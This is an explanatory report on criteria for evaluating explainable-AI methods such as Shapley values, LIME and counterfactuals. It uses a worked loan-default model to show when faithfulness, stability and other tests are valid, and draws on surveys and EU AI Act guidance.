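# Criteria for evaluating explainable AI methods and the conditions under which they are valid

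## What is evaluated, and what a criterion needs in order to be valid

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. The model takes a set of input values, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the most likely diagnosis for a patient. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. Many of the most accurate ones, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complex for that, and practitioners call them black boxes.

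*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanation methods by three distinctions. A post-hoc method explains a model after it has been trained, whereas a model that is explainable by design needs no separate explainer. A local explanation gives the reasons for one prediction, and a global one describes the model's overall logic. Some methods work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs, while others depend on the internals of one kind of model. The main subject here is the post-hoc, local explanation of models for tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature.

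These explanations need checking because different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. People also tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues note in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluation.

### A loan model as the running example

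Consider a bank whose model uses four yes/no features of a loan applicant: high card utilisation (U), a short credit history (H), a past delinquency (D) and many recent credit inquiries (Q). Each equals 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it does not. The model computes the score

s = −6 + 4UH + 3D + 2.5Q

The score s is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. A score of 0 means a default probability of one half, and the bank denies the loan when s is above 0. The term 4UH is an interaction because it adds 4 only when utilisation is high and the history is short. The effect sizes follow an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). This report adds the intercept of −6 so that every applicant gets a decision.

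The applicant has all four features, so s = 3.5, the default probability is 0.97 and the bank denies the application. A reference applicant with none of them scores −6. Of the 16 possible profiles, the bank denies only the three with high utilisation, a short history and at least one of the other two problems. Because the formula is known here, unlike with a real black box, we can see what each kind of explanation gets right.

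### Feature attribution

The most common form of explanation gives each feature a number for its importance or contribution. One way to obtain the numbers is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Start with the reference applicant, switch the four features one at a time to the denied applicant's values, and note how much s changes at each switch. Then average each feature's change over all 24 possible orders. In symbols, for n features and v(S) the score when only the features in the set S have switched, feature i receives

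φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i.

For the loan, D always adds 3 and Q always adds 2.5. Utilisation (U) adds 4 if the credit history (H) has already switched and nothing if it has not. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so U receives 2, and H likewise receives 2. The four shares (U 2, H 2, D 3, Q 2.5) add up to 9.5, the difference between 3.5 and −6. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list this as one of the properties that justify the method. Another is symmetry, which means that features with interchangeable roles in the model, such as U and H, receive equal shares if their values are also equal. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed this calculation for explaining loan denials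 at the US bank Wells Fargo.

The result depends heavily on the reference. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who has the same short history, delinquency and inquiries but low utilisation. That person scores −0.5 and gets the loan. The difference to explain is now 4. U receives all of it, and the other three features receive 0. Nair and colleagues do not prescribe a reference. The options they discuss include the median of each feature and the point on the decision boundary nearest to the applicant.

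SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, starts from the model's average prediction instead of the prediction for a single reference applicant. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) define it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, SHAP fills in absent features by averaging over the values they are likely to take, given the features already present. This can change which features receive non-zero attributions, as well as the scale of the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and the version based on conditional averages still gave those seven non-zero attributions, while the version with a fixed reference gave them zero.

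LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. Each variation is weighted by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original input and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so closer variations count more. For the loan applicant, a weighted fit to the log-odds of all 16 profiles gives D and Q their true effects of 3 and 2.5 at any width. The coefficients of U and H change with the width. They are 2 each when the neighbourhood is very wide, 2.9 when σ is 1, and close to 4 when it is very narrow.

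The simplest approach, feature ablation, removes a feature and measures what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the effects. In their classification, feature ablation retrains the model without the feature and measures the loss over a whole dataset. For a single prediction, it is more practical to keep the model fixed and replace the feature with a reference value. From here on, "feature ablation" refers to this replacement.

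| Method | U | H | D | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference applicant with no adverse features | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| LIME-style linear fit, σ = 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.5 | 11.3 |
| Feature ablation, one feature at a time | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

Ablation counts the joint effect of U and H twice, so its numbers add up to more than 9.5. It can also miss an effect entirely. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place, so ablation attributes the penalty to neither factor.

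### Other forms of explanation

A feature set lists some features without scoring them. It often consists of the top few features of an attribution, so it depends on the choices made in computing that attribution. For example, D and Q have the two highest Shapley values, but U and H have the two largest ablation effects.

A rule explanation is an if-then statement, such as "if utilisation is high, the history is short and there is a past delinquency, then the bank denies the loan". This rule holds for every profile that meets its conditions. The rule "if there is a past delinquency and many inquiries, then the bank denies the loan" fits the applicant but fails for anyone who has only those two problems, because that person scores −0.5.

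Feature profiles show how the output changes as one feature varies. A partial dependence plot, the usual example, sets the feature to each of its values in turn for everyone in a dataset and plots the average output. If 30% of the bank's applicants have a short history, moving U from 0 to 1 raises the average score by 1.2, although it raises this applicant's score by 4.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either across all inputs or only near one input. LIME's linear model is a local surrogate. A small decision tree that imitates the bank's decisions for all applicants would be a global one.

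Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. In the running example, low card utilisation would have been enough, because it brings s down to −0.5. Removing only the delinquency leaves s at 0.5, and removing only the inquiries leaves it at 1, so neither change would have been enough.

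People draw conclusions from a counterfactual that it does not support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who learns that an account balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000 would secure the loan, and who plans to save up over two years. The applicant assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older makes no difference. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the model, and the applicant cannot tell. In the loan model above, low utilisation guarantees approval whatever the other features are, since s can then be at most −0.5. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gives no such guarantee.

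Finally, an explanation may consist of words. A US lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. The notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it is usually a set of features written in prose. Günther and colleagues propose a fuller text. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, includes advice to build up savings of 100 DM and a note that this advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

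### Criterion, test procedure and metric

If the bank's notice has room for two reasons, it would list delinquency and inquiries using Shapley values, but utilisation and credit history using ablation. Shanklin and colleagues observe that an applicant whose utilisation had been misreported would get no hint of the error from the notice based on Shapley values. To decide which method is better, an evaluator needs a criterion (the property the explanation should have), a test procedure (the steps that produce evidence about that property) and a metric (the formula that turns the evidence into a score).

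In this example, the criterion is that the features with the highest attributions should be the ones the model relies on most. The procedure is a perturbation test, which sets one feature at a time to its reference value and records the fall in s. The metric is the correlation between the falls and the attributions, with 1 as the best possible score. The falls are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Ablation necessarily scores 1 because its attributions are those same falls. The Shapley values score −0.75, which is worse than unrelated numbers would score on average.

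Yet the Shapley calculation is correct. Shapley values divide a joint effect between the features that produce it, whereas the test measures the effect of removing one feature alone. The two agree when the model has no interactions between features. The absence of interactions is therefore a condition of validity for using this test on Shapley values, meaning that it must hold for the score to measure the stated criterion. A bank that overlooked this condition would reject a correctly computed explanation.

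The problem also occurs outside toy models. LIME indicates a feature's local importance to the model, while SHAP indicates how far the feature moves the prediction from the average. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, found that evaluations generally ignore this difference. Existing tests mostly compare the outputs of both methods with feature importance.

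Velmurugan and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and identified where each of 20 criteria applies. In their guidelines, they look for conditions in four places.

- **The setting.** An adverse action notice explains why the bank denied a loan instead of approving it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this favours a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, so a score computed against an ideal applicant may answer a question nobody in that setting asked.
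- **The data.** One test compares each explanation with those of a few representative cases, and it is unclear how to choose such cases in a table with many features.
- **The model.** An evaluator can compare an explanation with the model's own workings only if the model is a glass box, simple enough to supply the correct answer.
- **The form of the explanation.** A partial dependence plot does not single out the features behind a prediction, so no test can show that it singled out the wrong ones.

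Publications on metrics often don't state these conditions. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form on which a metric's developers would record the property it is meant to measure, the models and data used to produce the reported results, and the known cases where it fails.

### Three levels of evaluation

None of the tests described so far involves people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard way to classify evaluations, by who takes part and what the task is.

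Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their real task or part of it. For the loan model, loan officers might review actual denials with and without explanations, and the evaluator would count the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help in the same task. This level of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive.

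Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might instead use an explanation and a loan applicant's profile to predict the model's output, or to say what would have to change for the output to be different. These last two tasks test whether participants understand the model, so the correct answer depends on what the model outputs, even when that output is wrong about the applicant.

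Functionally-grounded evaluation measures quality with a formal stand-in, such as the correlation computed above, instead of experiments with people. It requires few resources and is repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

Human judgement does not settle every criterion. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, people cannot reliably tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty. People may also find an explanation plausible even though it misdescribes the model. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately, even when users are available to judge explanations.

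An evaluation's level is separate from whether it is designed for a particular use. Most of the studies that Velmurugan and colleagues reviewed are general-purpose evaluations, which compare explanation methods without targeting a specific domain or task. A bank that runs a perturbation test on its own loan model is also doing functionally-grounded evaluation, but for a known purpose.

### One name, several criteria

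Anyone comparing published scores has to check what each metric's name means, because the same word often stands for different properties. The worst case is "fidelity", which Bodria and colleagues use for how well a surrogate model reproduces the black box's decisions. Many of the studies in Velmurugan and colleagues' review use it for whether an explanation identifies the features that are important to the model's output. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, the rule about delinquency and inquiries returns the correct decision for the loan applicant but leaves out the two features whose interaction has the largest effect.

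"Completeness" has at least three meanings. Velmurugan and colleagues cite one survey that defines it by the number of data points an explanation covers and another that defines it by how much of the model's behaviour the explanation captures. Shanklin and colleagues found that some authors use it as a synonym for faithfulness.

"Stability" can refer to either of two similar requirements. Bodria and colleagues use it to mean that similar records receive similar explanations. They measure it by comparing an input with its neighbours and taking the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) lists it as the requirement that identical instances receive identical explanations. LIME generates random variations of the input, so two runs on the same applicant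 can produce different explanations and fail the second requirement. Shapley values computed exactly with a fixed reference always meet that requirement, but they may still change sharply between similar applicants.

The names below apply from here on, whatever a given study calls the property.

| Name | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation represents the behaviour of the model it explains | Fidelity, completeness |
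| Internal correctness | Whether the features an explanation names as important are the ones the model uses | Fidelity, faithfulness, soundness, truthfulness |
| External correctness | Whether the output indicated by an explanation, or by the mechanism behind it, matches the model's output | Fidelity, precision, exactness, adherence |
| Explanation completeness | How much of the model's behaviour an explanation captures | Broadness |
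| Stability | Whether similar inputs receive similar explanations | Continuity, robustness |
| Repeatability | Whether repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation | Identity, stability |

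## Choosing criteria to fit the purpose and the setting

An explanation can rarely do well on every criterion, so an evaluator has to decide which matter most. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports this as a conclusion of a research seminar on evaluation. One participant, Timo Speith, had counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications.

Choosing criteria starts with what the explanation is for. The bank in the running example may have to explain the same denial to several people. The applicant wants to know what to change, or whether the bank got a fact wrong. A loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the model. An auditor checks whether the model relies on something the law forbids, and a developer looks for faults to fix. Two reasons in plain words may be enough for the applicant, but the auditor needs to know about every feature that affects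 the model's output.

The choice of data and model also depends on whether the evaluation compares methods in general or serves one application. A researcher who compares SHAP with LIME can use any data and any model, including a glass box, but a bank has to test explanations of the black box it runs.

### Guidelines for tabular data

Velmurugan and colleagues wrote their guidelines to help with these choices. They searched two databases and four publishers' libraries and found 11,884 records dated up to 6 February 2023. They removed duplicates, reviews and work without peer review, which left 5,928 records. They then screened titles and abstracts, which left 151, and read the full texts, which left 65. They drew 20 criteria from these studies, in six groups that they call dimensions of quality. The table uses the names set out above for stability and repeatability.

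| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to the model | Internal correctness; external correctness; explanation completeness; necessity (whether the output depends on the features named); sufficiency (whether those features are enough to produce it); descriptive accuracy (whether the explanation shows the relationships between features that the model has captured) |
| Invariance | Repeatability; stability; separability (different inputs receive different explanations); synonymity (models that behave alike receive similar explanations) |
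| Fidelity to the ground truth | Coverage (the share of cases to which an explanation applies); realism (agreement with the real world); realism of synthetic data (whether the cases that a method generates resemble the training data) |
| Complexity | Computation time; parsimony (how short and simple the explanation is) |
| Safety | Adversarial robustness (whether the explanation exposes a sensitive feature even for inputs designed to hide its influence); subgroup fairness (equally good explanations for different groups of people) |
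| Application utility | Suitability for the prediction task; prediction appraisal (whether the explanation helps to tell right predictions from wrong ones); degree of explainability (how well it answers a set of standard questions) |

Velmurugan and colleagues rate 15 of the criteria as appropriate, conditional or inappropriate for each evaluation purpose, data type, model and form of explanation. Computation time is appropriate in every setting. External correctness requires only that the explanation or the mechanism behind it indicate an output. Necessity is appropriate for feature attributions, feature sets and rules, conditional for time series and real applications, and inappropriate for feature profiles.

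The guidelines give the least help with the criteria closest to practical use. The five criteria under safety and application utility have no marks, and three of them (adversarial robustness, prediction appraisal and degree of explainability) appear in only one study each. Subgroup fairness compares groups' scores on another criterion, so it is valid under the same conditions as that criterion. Suitability for the prediction task takes a different form in every domain.

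The guidelines also leave out counterfactuals, global explanations and transparent models. Velmurugan and colleagues exclude counterfactuals because they have their own requirements. A bank that tells applicants what would have changed the decision therefore needs another source of evaluation criteria. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues covers explanations by example, a category that includes counterfactuals. Fifteen of its 41 groups of metrics have direct support in the literature for that category.

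### Two cases

Velmurugan and colleagues apply the guidelines to two invented organisations. The first is a university that uses a model to flag students at risk of failing. Staff need to know which features led to a flag so that they can offer the right support, such as mentoring. The university has many explanation methods to choose from and no agreed metric for comparing them.

Velmurugan and colleagues recommend that a university write a checklist of simple requirements, count how many each method meets, and test the highest-scoring methods further. The idea comes from a single study of school dropout, in which the requirements included providing local explanations and showing interactions between features.

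A checklist is quick, but a plain count gives every requirement the same weight. Shapley values explain one student's flag but do not show interactions. A partial dependence plot for two features shows their interaction but averages over all students. Each method meets one of the two requirements just mentioned, so they score the same, although only Shapley values can help staff with a particular student. The university should therefore treat local explanation as compulsory and count points only among the methods that provide it. The checklist also covers only the kind of information a method provides, so the later tests are needed to check whether that information is correct.

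The other organisation is a firm that uses logs of past events to predict undesirable outcomes in its business processes. It wants to test necessity (whether the model would make the same prediction without a given feature) and sufficiency (whether the features named in an explanation are enough to produce the prediction). The only study of either criterion in the review used tabular data, so both are conditional for time series. Event logs are not strictly time series, but Velmurugan and colleagues think the same restriction may apply and suggest that the firm test internal correctness instead.

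A firm that tests only internal correctness will learn which features the model uses, but not which ones the outcome depended on. In the loan example, a past delinquency adds 3 to the applicant's score, so an explanation that names it is internally correct. But the bank would have denied the loan even without the delinquency, so it was not necessary for the denial.

The substitute also leaves the firm with few tests. The firm can't use comparison with a glass box because its model is opaque. Comparison with a full Shapley calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many features. The remaining option is perturbation tests, but Velmurugan and colleagues point out that their results can change with the size and type of the perturbation.

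It is unclear how to apply the necessity test to time series, because the test is calculated on individual features and a time series is a value that changes over time. Much of this difficulty disappears if the firm's model receives one row per process, with fixed columns such as the time elapsed and the number of steps completed. The firm could then learn more from a small trial of the necessity test than from an established test of a different property.

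### Which marks to follow

Some of the marks follow from what a criterion means, so further research will not change them. Separability, for example, is inappropriate for rules because a rule is supposed to cover many cases. If the bank denies anyone with high utilisation, a short history and a past delinquency, two applicants who meet those conditions and differ only in their recent inquiries should receive the same rule.

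Other marks only reflect what researchers have done so far. Velmurugan and colleagues call realism of synthetic data inappropriate for evaluation in an application because the surveyed studies measured it only when testing new or extended explanation methods. But a bank that uses LIME has good reason to check whether the variations LIME generates resemble real applicants. Similarly, Velmurugan and colleagues mark coverage as conditional in applications because all the studies that measured it were general-purpose, and they say they could not tell why.

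A favourable mark may also rest on little evidence. Four of the 15 marked criteria are based on one study each: explanation completeness, necessity, sufficiency and descriptive accuracy. The guidelines list descriptive accuracy as appropriate for tabular data, but the study behind it assumes that every feature has discrete values. The loan model's yes/no features meet this assumption, but income in pounds meets it only if the bank first sorts it into bands.

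Velmurugan and colleagues approve separability as a criterion for feature attributions because these often explain a single data point, but the criterion can penalise correct explanations. Suppose two loan applicants both have low utilisation, a past delinquency and many inquiries, but only one has a short credit history. A short history has no effect on the score when utilisation is low. Compared with the reference applicant who has no adverse features, both applicants have Shapley values of 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries and 0 for the rest. Both explanations are correct, but a separability test would count the match as a failure.

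An evaluator should drop a test with an unfavourable mark if its score would no longer measure the criterion, but can reasonably try it if the only objection is that nobody has done so before. The search behind the guidelines ended in February 2023, so it is also worth looking for newer studies.

### Five levels of dependence on the model and data

Dembinsky and colleagues sort their 41 groups of metrics into five levels, according to how much the metrics depend on or interfere with the model and the data.

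| Level | What the test uses | Groups | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Only the explanation and the input | 13 | Count the reasons in the notice |
| II | The model's outputs or internal activations | 13 | Compare a surrogate tree's outputs with the bank's decisions |
| III | Altered inputs | 7 | Set utilisation to its reference value and record the fall in s |
| IV | An altered model | 6 | Retrain the model without utilisation |
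| V | Specially chosen data or models | 2 | Explain a model whose formula is known |

Only levels I to III evaluate an explanation in its original context. At level III the inputs change, but the model is still the one that denied the loan, so its responses are evidence about that model. Level IV replaces the original model. If the bank retrains without utilisation, the new model may rely more heavily on a related feature. Its accuracy shows whether lending decisions need utilisation data, but not why the old model denied this applicant.

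At level V, the evaluator picks data or a model for which the correct explanation is known, such as the loan formula. The formula shows how Shapley values divide an interaction, but we can't infer from it that they accurately describe a particular bank's neural network.

This limits what a bank can learn from published comparisons. The largest of the 41 groups, at level V, covers tests on datasets that include a correct explanation, either built into the data or supplied by human annotators. It draws on 119 of the 362 sources. Dembinsky and colleagues consider the higher levels more useful to researchers who assess a method in general than to practitioners with a fixed application. Velmurugan and colleagues judge glass-box tests impractical in real applications.

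The levels also show which criteria the bank can test without touching its model. Tests of brevity and of agreement with human expectations are almost all at levels I and II. Tests of stability require a change to the input or the model, so the bank would use those at level III. Tests of faithfulness exist at every level.

Level I tests take little effort to run, but a bad explanation can easily pass them. Suppose the bank sends every denied applicant the same two reasons. The notices would be short, repeatable and perfectly stable, but many would be wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example in the 2025 preprint of their review. In rough order of importance, they rank faithfulness first, then repeatability and stability, then brevity and agreement with expectations, and finally coverage and speed. They add that a particular use may call for a different order.

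Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore advise using several complementary metrics and comparing the results with those of naive or random explanations. For example, the bank would learn something useful if its notices scored no better than two reasons drawn at random.

### How priorities vary with use

Surveys give some evidence of how the order changes. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI to rate the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale. They assigned each expert one of five applications (personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending), and the expert rated the criteria separately for up to six uses of an explanation. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the criteria.

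| Criterion | Improving the model | Assessing its capability | Supporting a decision | Adjusting the system | Learning about the domain | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Translucence | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.29 | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Communication of uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.31 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
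| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 3.86 | 3.89 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.37 |
| Compactness | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 3.03 |

An explanation is translucent if it includes its limits, such as the conditions under which it holds, and interactive if users can ask follow-up questions and get answers.

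Completeness varies most, ranking third of the 12 criteria for auditing and last for decision support. One expert commented that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, which is usually not the aim when someone has a single decision to make. Faithfulness never averages below 4.09, even for assessing capability, where three criteria rank above it.

The experts' ratings of the criteria varied significantly with the use (p = 0.038) but not with the application. The second result is weak evidence that the application makes no difference, because each application had only about seven experts.

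Liao and colleagues also surveyed crowd workers who owned financial assets, as likely users of an investment tool. The workers learned the definitions in a training task and then rated the criteria for every use except improving the model. Liao and colleagues excluded five people who finished in under ten minutes, which left 32 sets of answers.

Experts and users agreed on much, and both ranked faithfulness highly, but they differed on how an explanation should adapt to its reader. For assessing what a system can do, users rated personalisation 4.28, tied with comprehensibility for first, while experts rated it 3.63 and ranked it ninth. For decision support, experts ranked interactivity first and users ranked it seventh. A bank that asks only its data scientists what applicants need could therefore set the wrong priorities.

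Both groups gave translucence and the communication of uncertainty overall averages above 4.1. Neither is among the 20 criteria of Velmurugan and colleagues. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out confidence because they regard a confidence score as a separate piece of explanation, which evaluators should test separately. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty, and they suggest checking whether people can tell from the explanation when a prediction is uncertain. An evaluator who starts from the list of available metrics may never consider these two criteria.

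The surveys also suggest that brevity may be a poor measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. Users gave compactness an overall average of 2.98, the lowest of the 12 criteria, and comprehensibility 4.05. Liao and colleagues note that an explanation by example can be easier to understand than a list of features without being shorter.

All these figures measure opinions. Liao and colleagues warn that their samples are small and that the ratings may not match how people behave. For example, someone who rates faithfulness as very important may still accept an unfaithful explanation.

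Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. The evaluator multiplies a method's score on each criterion by the criterion's importance rating for the intended use, then adds up the results. High scores on other criteria can therefore offset poor faithfulness. Suppose an auditor scores two methods from 0 to 1 on three criteria. Method A gets 0.9 for faithfulness, 0.5 for completeness and 0.5 for comprehensibility. Method B gets 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With the experts' ratings for auditing as weights, A totals 8.0 and B totals 8.5. B ranks higher even though it is less faithful and both groups rated faithfulness highest for this use. An auditor would do better to set a minimum for faithfulness and apply the weights only to methods that reach it.

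### Criteria derived from the EU AI Act

Regulation can also shape the purpose of an explanation. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, argues that quality criteria depend heavily on the application. It contrasts software that analyses job applications with software that inspects car bodies.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, creates a right to explanation for most of the systems it classes as high-risk. Legal scholars dispute whether this requires anyone to use explainable AI methods. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (2025), Krutský, Němeček and colleagues work out which criteria would matter if an organisation did use them. They condense 17 properties from earlier work into six criteria. Faithfulness applies in every case, but whether the other five apply depends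 on the system's main impact and on what the reader wants from the explanation.

| Impact or purpose | Criteria to prioritise alongside faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Impact: safety-critical or autonomous operation | Robustness, verifiability |
| Impact: surveillance and control | Intuitiveness |
| Impact: access to rights or resources | Verifiability, actionability |
| Impact: influence on behaviour | Actionability |
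| Purpose: check a decision against expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| Purpose: understand how to change a decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |
| Purpose: check compliance with regulation | Verifiability, scalability |
| Purpose: improve the model | Actionability, scalability |

Robustness here covers stability and repeatability. Verifiability means an expert can compare the explanation with existing knowledge, and scalability means the method remains practical for large models.

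Krutský and colleagues give the example of a school that is considering software to detect cheating from camera footage. The main impact is surveillance, so intuitiveness is a priority. The school also wants to check the software against its own experience of spotting cheats, so robustness and verifiability are priorities too. For the loan model, the impact is on access to resources, so verifiability and actionability come first. An applicant who wants a different outcome also needs an intuitive explanation, while an auditor needs a method that scales.

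The researchers based these priorities on their own reading of the Act's categories and have not tested them beyond the school example. A bank can use the priorities to justify its choice of criteria, but not to establish what a regulator would accept. Krutský and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness, whereas the experts surveyed by Liao and colleagues rated the two separately and gave completeness very different importance for auditing and for decision support, so an auditor who follows the short list should still test completeness separately.

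Verifiability requires that an expert be able to compare the explanation with what is known, but the two need not agree. A bank that scored explanations by their agreement with its officers would give low scores to faithful explanations of a faulty model, which are the ones an auditor most needs to see.

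## Criteria that need the explanation to indicate an output

One way to test faithfulness is to compare the model's output with the output the explanation indicates for the same input. This tests external correctness, which Velmurugan and colleagues limit to cases where the explanation, or the mechanism behind it, indicates an output. Otherwise the evaluator has nothing to compare with the model's output.

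The table applies this condition to the applicant with all four adverse features, whom the bank denies with a score of 3.5. The 16 possible profiles count equally here and in the rest of the section unless stated otherwise.

| Explanation | What supplies an output | Output for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-style linear fit, σ = 1 | The linear model, with its intercept of −8.1 | 3.2, deny |
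| Shapley values | Their sum, added to the reference score of −6 | 3.5, deny |
| Rule "U, H and D, so deny" | The second half of the rule | Deny |
| Partial dependence plot for U | The plotted average at U = 1 | −1.25, approve |
| Ablation effects | Nothing | None |
| List of the top two features | Nothing | None |

Ablation measures the effect of removing each feature separately, and nothing in the method implies that these effects add up to the score. If an evaluator still added them to the reference score, got 7.5 and reported an error of 4, that error would come from the evaluation rather than the explanation.

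*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) defines a local explanation as a pair (R, g), where R is a region around the explained input and g is a classifier that gives an output for every point in R. Any explanation that fits this definition therefore indicates an output. LIME and the rule-based method Anchors both fit it. External correctness then depends on whether g agrees with the model inside R, and coverage depends on the size of R. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that methods that use a local linear model sometimes leave R unspecified, so it is unclear which other inputs the linear model should fit. The evaluator then has to choose a region, and the choice can change the result.

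Velmurugan and colleagues found four procedures for testing external correctness. Evaluators measure a surrogate's accuracy, check the output that a rule or profile indicates, try to tell the classes apart using only the explanations, or compare decision boundaries.

### Surrogate accuracy

A surrogate produces an output itself, so the evaluator can test it by running it and the model on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. For the loan model, the Shapley values and the reference score can be turned into a linear surrogate, −6 + 2U + 2H + 3D + 2.5Q, which matches the bank's decision for 14 of the 16 profiles. The two errors are for applicants with a past delinquency, many inquiries and only one of the other two problems. The surrogate scores them 1.5 and denies them, while the model scores them −0.5 and approves them. The LIME-style fit makes the same two errors.

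Agreement on 14 of 16 profiles, or 88%, is only one profile more than a surrogate would get by approving everyone. The bank denies only three profiles, so that surrogate would agree 81% of the time. *LEAFAGE* (2018), which presents an explanation method of that name, used a similar baseline and found that its local surrogates and LIME's both did better than always predicting the most common class.

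The result also depends on which inputs the evaluator uses. Suppose profiles closer to the applicant count more, with the weights LIME uses when σ is 1. The LIME-style fit then agrees with the model only 79% of the time, because both errors are on profiles that differ from the applicant in just one feature. But approving everyone agrees only 50% of the time, so the fit's lead over this baseline grows from 6 percentage points to 29.

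Bodria and colleagues describe fidelity as agreement between the surrogate and the model it explains on the instances used to train the surrogate. A surrogate flexible enough to memorise those instances would score perfectly but could still disagree with the model on new inputs, so agreement on new inputs is better evidence of fidelity.

Testing an explanation on fresh inputs can still favour one method. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) presents LEAF, a software framework for evaluating local linear explanations. LEAF measures agreement on random variations of the explained input, generated in the same way as LIME's. Amparore and colleagues warn that this may favour LIME, which fits its linear model to such variations. In one of their examples, where a random forest predicts whether a person is a frequent consumer of caffeine, LIME scores 0.76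 for local agreement and SHAP 0.38. The low score shows that the SHAP values make a poor local surrogate, but not that they misstate the features' contributions, which SHAP measures against background values instead of nearby inputs.

A surrogate can also agree closely with the model while using different features. Suppose the applicants in the bank's data have a short credit history exactly when they have many recent inquiries. A surrogate that replaces H with Q in the loan formula would reproduce every decision without using credit history. It would be externally correct on these data but not internally correct.

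### Agreement by construction

Shapley values always pass one version of this test, because adding them to the reference score gives exactly the applicant's score of 3.5. Each order of switching features starts at the reference applicant and ends at the real one, so the changes must add up to the difference between their scores. Agreement at the explained input is therefore no evidence that the values divide this difference correctly. Giving each feature 2.375, a quarter of the 9.5 difference, would produce the same agreement.

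Amparore and colleagues measure agreement at the explained input with a score that they call local concordance:

local concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

Here f(x) is the model's output and g(x) is the surrogate's. SHAP is certain to score 1 only in the trivial case where the explanation keeps every feature. In the paper's caffeine example, the forest's output is 0.72. Keeping only the four most important features lowers the SHAP total to 0.67, and SHAP's local concordance is 0.95. LIME averages 0.78 with four features.

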